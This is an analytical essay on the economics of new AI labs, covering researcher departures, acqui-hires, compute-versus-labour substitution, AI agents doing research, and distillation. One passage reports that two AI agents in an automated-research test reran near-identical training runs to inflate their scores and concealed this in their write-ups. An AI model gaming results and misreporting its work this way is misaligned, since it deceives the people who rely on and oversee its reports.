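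The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati told her staff that the lab had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to the publication Core Memory. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had said on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday. She added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. Zoph and both companies did not comment on the record to Fortune, and no public evidence establishes which account is correct. By the Thursday, two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reportedly leaving too.

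A fourth cofounder, Lilian Weng, stepped down on 28 July 2026. She wrote that her health could no longer sustain the constant stress and heavy workload. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining to work on using AI models to build better ones, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026).

| Researcher | Left Thinking Machines | Went to | Later move |
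|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch, cofounder | October 2025 | Meta | Leaving Meta, September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph, cofounder | January 2026 | OpenAI | Left in June 2026, joined Google in August |
| Luke Metz, cofounder | January 2026 | OpenAI | Joined Meta, August 2026 |
| Sam Schoenholz | January 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |
| Lia Guy | January 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |
| Ian O'Connell | January 2026 | Not reported | None reported |
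| Lilian Weng, cofounder | July 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |

Money was probably the main reason for the January departures. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at the lab told Fortune that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also said that unclear product plans had frustrated some employees, though the lab had recently dealt with this, and suspected that Simo wanted to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. All of this comes from that one anonymous source.

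The big companies then had trouble keeping the same people. Zoph left OpenAI on 19 June after five months, with no public explanation, according to WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026). In August he became a vice-president of research at Google, which wanted his experience in reinforcement learning and post-training for its Gemini models, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026) reported. Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026) reported that Metz joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs the same month. Tulloch stayed at Meta for about eleven months and delayed leaving until the company had launched its new Muse models, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026).

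High pay and plenty of compute don't guarantee that people will stay. These stays of five to eleven months are also shorter than the two years the billion-dollar lab has planned for its experiments and for training one model. A founder should expect to lose some senior people before the final run finishes, and would be wise to have at least two who understand each part of the run.

Thinking Machines kept operating after it lost four cofounders in under ten months. It announced its gigawatt agreement with Nvidia in March and released Inkling in July. In September investors were discussing a round of $1 billion or more that would value the lab at at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. That would be more than three times the valuation investors had agreed to when all four cofounders were there.

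### Hiring a team without buying the company

Some large companies hire most of a start-up's researchers at once. Typically, the large company pays to license the start-up's technology and hires the founders and much of their team. Most of the licence fee goes to the start-up's investors, and the start-up continues with fewer people and usually a less ambitious plan. The large company gets the team quickly without taking over the whole business, and it may also hope to avoid some of the scrutiny that competition authorities give to a full merger.

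Google made the best-known deal of this kind in 2024. It paid $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Character.AI's cofounder Noam Shazeer returned to Google, where he became a co-leader of Gemini. In June 2026 he left for OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *Google VP Engineering, Gemini Co-Lead Leaves For OpenAI* (2026). *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) reported that he went there to research methods of building models. The deal had kept him at Google for less than two years, though Google still had its licence and the other people it had hired.

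Seven weeks later, Google lost more of Gemini's leadership when Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals left with Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat to found Discovery Loop, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind shakeup*.

In 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab. That year it also hired Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders.

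Such deals can limit investors' losses on a new lab, because a larger company may still pay for the team if the research fails. Leonis Capital cites Inflection, Adept and Character.AI as examples, and thinks this protection partly explains why investors accept high valuations for labs with nothing to sell. The protection depends on the team staying together, since investors get nothing when researchers leave one by one.

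The law does little to stop researchers from moving between labs. California, where many of these labs are based, does not enforce most non-compete clauses, so researchers can usually join a rival straight away. Trade-secret law still forbids them from taking code or documents, but they can use their judgement at the new lab. Sequoia Capital notes that AI researchers can leave at any time, unlike athletes, who often sign long contracts.

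In Leonis Capital's data on 284 founders, American founders mostly come from Google, OpenAI and Meta, Chinese founders mostly from universities, and many European founders from Google DeepMind. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI largely hire from a separate pool of researchers, which may have protected them from the bidding that hurt Thinking Machines.

### Does the output really come from a few people?

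The high offers are some evidence that a few researchers do matter this much. Google, Meta and OpenAI see their own researchers' work directly, and they have run enough experiments to know how rare good judgement is. When they bid for a former employee, as OpenAI did for Zoph and Google did for Shazeer, they already know that person's work firsthand.

But a company may pay for a researcher for reasons other than research output. Hiring a rival's founder can weaken the rival. Investors can't see inside a lab, so they rely on the founders' past jobs and on who else has joined. A famous researcher is therefore worth more to a start-up than an equally good unknown one, because fame brings in money and other recruits.

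Access to compute also makes it harder to judge how much individual researchers matter. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and both had far more compute than most of their competitors. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that compute helps labs innovate. The researchers credited with that work may be exceptional, or they may be very good researchers who had the chips to test their ideas first. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they seldom know who proposed an experiment or how many colleagues it took to make it work.

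Thinking Machines released a large model, Inkling, six months after losing its chief technology officer and several colleagues, so it evidently didn't depend on any one of them. This is only rough evidence, because they may have made the most important decisions before leaving. The lab also says that Inkling is not the strongest model available, and nobody knows how good it would have been if the people who left had stayed.

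Inflection, Adept and Character.AI each lost their founders and much of their research staff together, and none has trained a leading model since. Leonis Capital treats all three as companies that could no longer continue independently, so a lack of money may be part of the reason. On this evidence, a lab can probably survive losing a few stars if several dozen experienced people remain, and that group is much harder to replace than any single founder.

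## Can compute replace researchers, or researchers replace compute?

The billion-dollar lab could instead spend the $2 million a year that one researcher costs on renting about 76 H100s at $3 an hour each. The better purchase depends on how well researchers and chips can substitute for each other. A careful researcher can get by with fewer experiments, and a lab with spare chips can try more ideas. Both kinds of substitution have limits, which economists have a standard way of describing.

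### The production formula

A production function gives the output that a producer gets from any amounts of its inputs. The usual choice for this question is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = (aC^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, for example the rate at which a lab improves its training methods. C is the compute available for research and L is research labour, both measured relative to what the lab has now, so each starts at 1. At that starting point, 1% more compute raises output by about a%, where the weight a is between 0 and 1. The exponent r determines how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by about 2% whenever pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute.

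Take a = 0.5 and suppose the lab gets ten times as much research labour with the same chips. An elasticity of 0.5 means r = −1, so output becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8.

More labour shrinks the second term towards zero, but the first stays at 0.5, so output cannot exceed 2. With an elasticity of 2, r = 0.5, and ten times the labour raises output to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3. In this case, output has no upper limit as labour grows.

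| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are called substitutes, and those with an elasticity below 1 complements.

The gain from extra staff also depends on the weight, a, and is smaller when chips already account for most of the cost. The billion-dollar lab plans to spend $646 million on experiments and other work before its final run, and $240 million on staff. If that split is right, a is about 0.73, and ten times the labour would multiply output by only 1.3 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 2.5 at an elasticity of 2.

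### What the labs' own choices suggest

Nobody outside the labs can measure their research output, so nobody can fit the formula to it directly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got around this by assuming that labs choose the cheapest mix of chips and people. If so,

ln(C/L) = elasticity × ln(pay ÷ price of compute) + constant,

and the slope of a line through the data gives the elasticity. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over that time, and the labs' compute per employee rose by more than the change in relative prices. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes.

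But an experiment that was informative about GPT-2 may be of little use for understanding a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which C is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run with its compute. They estimated this by dividing research compute by the compute used for training, then adjusting for how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. The price of such an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, because frontier runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

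| Data used | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, which slightly overstates the similarity for the raw-compute version. One estimate is just below 1, and the estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so its true value could easily be below 1 too.

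The weakest part of the data is research compute, which the labs don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that research compute is several times the compute of the final runs. The same proportional error every year would not distort the estimate, but labs probably experiment more now, relative to their final runs, than they did in 2016. The assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year. The estimate then depends on changes in headcount, and the headcounts include employees who do no research. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version "could be badly wrong".

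The idea behind the second version is still plausible, because labs test promising recipes at up to a tenth of the final scale to avoid being misled by small runs. For a lab that wants a frontier model, an elasticity below 1 seems the better guess. The elasticity could well be higher for a lab that works on small models, where one experiment costs a few hundred dollars.

Whitfill and Wu mainly wanted to know whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. In their model, algorithm quality A grows at the rate θA^φF^λ, where F is research effort from the CES formula, θ is a constant, φ shows whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ allows for duplicated work. With an elasticity above 1, growth can explode if φ + λ is greater than 1. With an elasticity below 1, φ alone must exceed 1, and then a fixed team of humans could set off the explosion without help from AI, which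 Whitfill and Wu think is unlikely.

The difference between an elasticity of 0.89 and one of 1.1 is crucial for that question, but it hardly matters to a lab planning its next two years, because even at 0.89, with a = 0.5, the upper limit on output is about 270 times the starting level.

### Chips or hires?

The two main estimates imply opposite hiring decisions when the price of compute changes. Suppose the billion-dollar lab's split of $760 million for compute and $240 million for staff is right at $3 per chip-hour, and the price then rises to $4. Assume for simplicity that all of the compute is for research. With an elasticity of 2.58, the lab should replace some chips with people, growing from 60 staff to about 83 and renting a third fewer chip-hours than planned. If the elasticity is zero, it should shrink to about 48 people, because each person still needs the same number of chips.

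A founder who doesn't know which estimate to believe can compare how much research each mistake would lose. If the lab hires 83 people and the true elasticity is zero, it gets 17% less research than it could have had. If it shrinks to 48 and the true elasticity is 2.58, it loses only about 2%. Keeping the number of chips per researcher roughly constant is therefore safer.

During a chip shortage, a lab that has money but can't get a bigger cluster may hire more researchers instead. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is low, many of them will spend their time waiting for chips.

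### Chips that do the researchers' work

So far, C and L have been separate purchases. But with an AI agent, a model that can write code, run experiments and read the results by itself, a lab can produce research labour by running chips. Whitfill and Wu account for this by defining labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies the lab can run. They assume each copy is as good as a person, and that agents contributed nothing before 2025.

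Two theoretical papers are more careful about what agents can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats chips for experiments, for running agents and for training as separate inputs, any of which can become the bottleneck, as can data and human labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that complement one another, with people doing whatever share AI can't. If agents did 80% of the work on a project instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, the project would take a fifth as long, and adding more agents wouldn't shorten it further.

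How large the human share still is depends on evidence, and the most direct tests have given agents a whole research project.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had to beat a strong existing method with 3,000 GPU-hours (about $8,000 at October 2026 prices) and no internet access.

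On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. The method also seems to have come from earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to improve their scores through random variation, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model was open about this in its write-up. A lab that uses such agents has to pay someone to check their results, which offsets some of the labour they save.

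Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but scored below the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. So coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less tightly defined task. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers and six days to work on each, with $3,000 for the model, plus GPU credits. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions. The agent had done all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both were rejected. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their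 own approach, and two papers is a very small sample. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had almost all the same problems.

In both projects the agent left more than half of its model budget unspent. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. More compute would not have made these projects succeed, because the agent didn't know what to do with the compute it had. It lacked the judgement to choose which experiments are worth running, which is what makes good researchers so expensive.

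A third test had a similar result. Five models with 12 hours and access to H100s all fell below the target on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research tasks, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

### Agents with a researcher in charge

Agents look much more useful when a person directs them or the goal is easy to measure. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention this. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's token output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, but this measures how much the researchers use the model, not how much they get done.

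The evaluation group METR tried to measure the benefit directly in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had an AI, so the benefit over working without one is presumably larger.

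METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

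We can't infer the elasticity from a doubling of progress either. With a = 0.5, output doubles if agents multiply research labour by 3.3 and the elasticity is 2, or if they multiply it by ten and the elasticity is a little above 0.5, and nobody knows the true multiple. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a shortage of experiments would be hard to see there. A new lab with a fixed cluster could face such a shortage much sooner.

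### Mirendil's bet on automation

Mirendil is a new lab built on the idea that agents can do most of the work of AI research. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, worked on Google's Gemini models and then at Anthropic, where Mehta started an effort to automate AI research. The company launched in June 2026 with $200 million at a valuation of about $1 billion, and raised another $1 billion in November (Rojas, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, 2026). The second round valued it at $5 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

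Mirendil's main evidence is its coding model, Mirendil-Base. The company says that one researcher working with agents pretrained it from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of compute, and concludes that with agents "the size of your team stops limiting what you can build" (Mirendil, 2026). *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) reports that the agents did more than 99% of the programming, experiments and debugging, while the researcher chose the direction and checked the results. The training data came from GitHub and the public web, with no distillation or synthetic data.

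In Mirendil's evaluation, Mirendil-Base predicted code in seven unfamiliar software projects better than several well-known base models, including ones from Nvidia and DeepSeek, and came second only to Kimi K3. This is a good result for one researcher, but a narrow one, because Mirendil-Base was built to predict code and the models it beat are general ones. The result also covers only pretraining, the stage with the clearest measure of success. An agent can tell whether a change helped by checking whether the loss fell, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such signal.

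At $2.74 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, $10 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a little more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek credited about 200 people on V3, but their work also included post-training and inventing much of the method. The later team could draw on two more years of published research and free software. Agents probably explain a large part of the difference in team size, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

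At $2 million a year, the project's researcher cost about $600,000 over those months, and the compute may have cost up to 17 times as much. In the billion-dollar lab's budget, the ratio of compute to labour spending is about three to one. Mirendil expects compute, data and researchers' judgement to become the main constraints on AI research, in place of specialist staff.

### Who gains more from agents?

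Agents help a small team most where it lacks expertise. A lab of ten people, unlike OpenAI, may have nobody who knows how to keep thousands of chips busy or clean trillions of tokens of text, and an agent that does either job passably could save it months of recruiting. A new lab can also buy an agent's work by the token, without a three-year contract for a cluster, and needs fewer of the people that larger companies keep trying to hire away. Mirendil wants to sell this kind of help, and by November it was testing Lor with selected customers. Lor runs hundreds of agents for days at a time.

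Even if agents replaced all 60 people at the billion-dollar lab and cost nothing to run, the $240 million saved on pay would buy only 32% more compute. The lab would still have a tiny fraction of a leading developer's chips.

Agents could also increase the leaders' advantage. OpenAI had about 60 times as many chips for research at the end of 2025 as the billion-dollar lab could rent, but its lead in researchers was probably smaller. Agents run on chips, so if they do the research, a lab with more chips also has more labour. If both labs have equally good agents and divide their chips between agents and experiments in the same proportions, OpenAI has 60 times as much labour and 60 times as much compute for experiments. Its output in the CES formula is then 60 times as high, whatever the elasticity. A small lab would then no longer be able to make up for its lack of chips by having better people.

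Research progress probably doesn't grow in proportion to effort, because many agents working at once will duplicate one another's ideas. If progress grew only with the square root of research effort, 60 times the effort would produce less than eight times the progress. But OpenAI runs its agents at cost and can use its newest models before anyone else.

The AI agents tested in 2026 could do the engineering but were poor at choosing experiments, so a small lab with excellent researchers could use them to test its own good ideas much faster. If agents also learn to choose experiments well, a lab's supply of chips will determine how many good ideas it has as well as how many it can test.

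## Can a lab with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Epoch AI pointed out in April 2026 that Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Labs at this kind of disadvantage are called compute-poor, and the labs they are chasing are called compute-rich. Most new labs have less than a tenth of a leading lab's compute. A tenth of Anthropic's compute spending in late 2026 would be about $4 billion a year, while the billion-dollar lab in the earlier budget has $380 million for compute.

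Compute-poor labs have still come close to the frontier at times. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. If those figures are right, DeepSeek got far more out of each operation, at least on the skills the benchmarks measured. In general,

effective gap = ratio of compute ÷ ratio of efficiency.

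An efficiency gain helps a smaller lab catch up only if it helps that lab more than the leaders. If the smaller lab gets three times as much from each operation as its competitor, a tenfold compute gap effectively shrinks to about 3.3-fold, but the gap stays tenfold if both labs make the same gain.

### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips can push researchers towards cheaper methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about earlier tokens, so that it needs less memory for long texts. It also developed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes reinforcement learning cheaper. To learn from an attempt, the training software has to know whether the attempt went better than expected. The usual method trained a second neural network, often about as large as the model, to predict the score. GRPO has the model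 attempt each problem several times and compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The software then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely, with no need to train the second network.

Epoch AI suggests that labs with less compute may also take more risks. An unusual design that fails wastes $5 million in a small final run and $500 million in a large one, so a leading lab has good reason to stick to a design it knows.

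But a lab needs compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and some ideas, such as the Transformer architecture behind nearly all modern language models, help large runs more than small ones. Suppose a new method doubles the efficiency of a 10^25 FLOP run and triples that of a 10^26 FLOP run. If both labs adopt it, the larger lab's advantage in effective compute grows from ten times to fifteen times.

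The leading labs also have more money for researchers, and they developed scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect labs with less compute to innovate much faster, and thinks the opposite is more likely. DeepSeek published both of its methods, so the richest labs could use them too.

### Copying the leaders' methods

A lab that copies a method doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments that preceded it. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 only about four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

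An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 in seven months, knowing only the outline of its architecture. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of how well a predicted protein shape matches the real one, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute. That is impressive for a small group, but the last ten points were the hard part, and Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient system overall.

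Compute-rich labs also copy others' work, and they can do it faster. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. A large lab reads the papers that open labs publish, and it has spare chips to test a rumour the same day.

Copying also leaves a lab behind the leaders. Even if the lab learned every detail of a competitor's model on the day it came out, it would need perhaps three months to train its own. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so the leaders' training runs would grow by about half in that time. Copying hasn't removed the need for experiments either, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs.

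Leading labs take the threat from competitors seriously. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, telling METR that the confidential information it removed "could accelerate other AI developers".

### Distillation

In the original form of distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one, its teacher, gives to every possible next token. Outsiders can rarely see those probabilities, so in practice a lab trains its own model on the teacher's written answers. A worked solution shows the student each step of the reasoning, which it would have to find by trial and error in reinforcement learning.

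DeepSeek tested this with R1 by training several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compared the results on three tests: AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest; MATH, a set of easier competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
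|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B model keeps most of R1's ability, although R1 has about 21 times as many parameters (671 billion in total). Training it for one pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 600 H100-hours at 35% utilisation. At $2.74 an hour, that costs less than $2,000.

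The student model had to be good already, though. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which for the 32B model comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. The total compute includes that run, so the saving from distillation should be measured against the total. Epoch AI finds that distillation can reduce the pretraining compute needed for a particular benchmark by several times on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Because the saving varies so much between the two tests, we can't infer much from it about a model's general ability.

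Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a broader test. Epoch AI reports that it beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Because the models are the same size, that means about one-sixth of the pretraining compute. Distillation was only one part of the training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction.

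OpenAI's small models suggest something similar. They probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

A lab can also collect a lot of data from a competitor's models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and says that MiniMax took over 13 million exchanges, according to Denain and Wu. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert guesses that each exchange contained around 10,000 tokens, which would make about 130 billion tokens in total, more than thirty times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. That is less than 1% of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, so the data would mainly be useful for post-training.

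Buying that much text is affordable. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $20 per million output tokens, according to the prices in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). At that price, 130 billion tokens would cost at most $2.6 million, around 2% of MiniMax's yearly R&D compute. But the customer would need a supplier that allows such use, and Anthropic's terms forbid it.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, but it can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning. A model that has to use software tools or fix a large program faces situations that its teacher's answers never covered, and it learns to handle them mostly by trial and error. Lambert and Epoch AI both expect followers to need their own training environments and checkers.

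### Why benchmarks flatter distilled models

In the Qwen results, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. On GPQA it gets 33.8%, where guessing would give 25%. MATH had become so easy that almost any decent student model did well on it, so judged on MATH alone, the smallest model would seem nearly as good as R1.

A lab can also choose which questions to ask the teacher model. If it collects a million solved mathematics problems, its own model will do well on mathematics tests, but those scores will be weak evidence of how well it answers questions on contract law. Small models can also store fewer facts, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many of them.

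Comparisons on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, support this suspicion. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Distillation could explain the difference, but so could leaked test questions or deliberate tuning for well-known benchmarks. The samples were also small, with fewer than ten tests in each group.

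### Starting from an open-weight model

A new lab can skip pretraining by downloading a strong open-weight model and spending its money on post-training. Pretraining a model like Inkling, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, costs about $37 million at 25% utilisation and $3 per chip-hour. If the experiments leading up to that run cost several times as much, the lab saves well over $100 million and months of work.

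Post-training can improve a model a great deal, as it did with OpenAI's o3. More recently, the Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training, with reinforcement learning in what it describes as hundreds of domains. By Moonshot's own measurements, the new model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On a longer coding test that the company built itself, the score rose only from 56% to 61%.

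Moonshot already knew Kimi K3 thoroughly and had the environments, the software for running them and the chips. An outsider would start without most of that and would also have to handle a very large model, since Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class with about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, holding one copy in memory takes nearly 40 H100s. Training every parameter with a common method takes about 16 bytes each, which requires about 600 H100s before counting any working memory. A lab with 14,500 chips could easily supply that many, but a university group would find it very hard to get them.

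The lab also depends on the original developer's decisions. It can't change the architecture much, often doesn't know what text the model was trained on, and may face licence restrictions. Developers also change their minds about openness. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing for open models, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to follow eventually. Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Baidu went the other way and released ERNIE 4.5 openly after DeepSeek did the same with R1.

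Open weights help small labs more than compute-rich labs, which gain little from them because they have better models of their own. But every small lab can download the same weights, so a new lab that starts from Kimi K3.1 Pro has to stand out through its post-training or its data.

### How much of a tenfold gap this closes

Epoch AI concludes that inventing methods probably doesn't favour compute-poor labs, and that copying helps both sides. Distillation is the exception, because it could bring a lab close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, and with far less if the lab cares about only a few skills. Epoch AI "weakly" guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. For example, a lab that needed three to five times less compute would still face an effective gap of two to three times.

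Epoch AI acknowledges that the essay's evidence is thin. Some of the examples measure savings in data and others measure savings in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute savings for a whole lab. Epoch AI also doesn't rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could let a lab with less compute catch up, though it notes that reasoning models came from OpenAI, which had ample compute.

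The conclusion seems right for a lab that wants the best general model. A lab can't multiply the savings from all four routes to get its total saving, because open-weight models may already have been built with distilled answers and copied methods. A lab that starts from Kimi K3.1 Pro and then distils Claude into it will save less than the two separate savings suggest.

### Sutskever's argument about research compute

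Ilya Sutskever thinks that comparing total compute makes small labs look weaker than they are. In November 2025, when his lab, SSI, had raised $3 billion, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that its competitors use much of their compute to serve customers. They also have to pay engineers and salespeople, and they divide their research among many projects, including product features. He argued that the compute they have left for any one research idea is much closer to what SSI has.

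Sutskever added that major breakthroughs have needed little compute. He and two colleagues trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, on two GPUs. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used no more than 64 GPUs. He accepted that more compute helps a lab that wants to build the very best system, especially when everyone is using the same approach.

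The spending figures allow a rough test. Suppose SSI had spent its $3 billion evenly over three years, all of it on research compute.

| Competitor | Total compute per year | R&D compute per year | Total, compared with SSI | R&D, compared with SSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | 7 times | 4 times |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about $9 billion | 17 times | 9 times |
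| Anthropic, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | about $40 billion | about $26 billion | 40 times | 26 times |

The last row assumes that Anthropic used a third of its compute to serve customers. The comparison favors SSI because it leaves out what SSI had to pay its staff.

Sutskever was right that the research gap is smaller than the total gap. Excluding the compute used to serve customers roughly halved OpenAI's lead in 2025, and better ideas could plausibly overcome a fourfold gap with Anthropic. But a year later, the leaders had grown enough to cancel out that reduction. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and even half of that would be 25 times SSI's assumed budget.

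His point about divided research is stronger. If OpenAI had spread $9 billion evenly over nine research directions, SSI could have matched it in one. But a large lab can move chips to a new direction as soon as it hears the direction works, so the small lab's advantage lasts only while the idea stays secret or the people who understand it stay at the lab.

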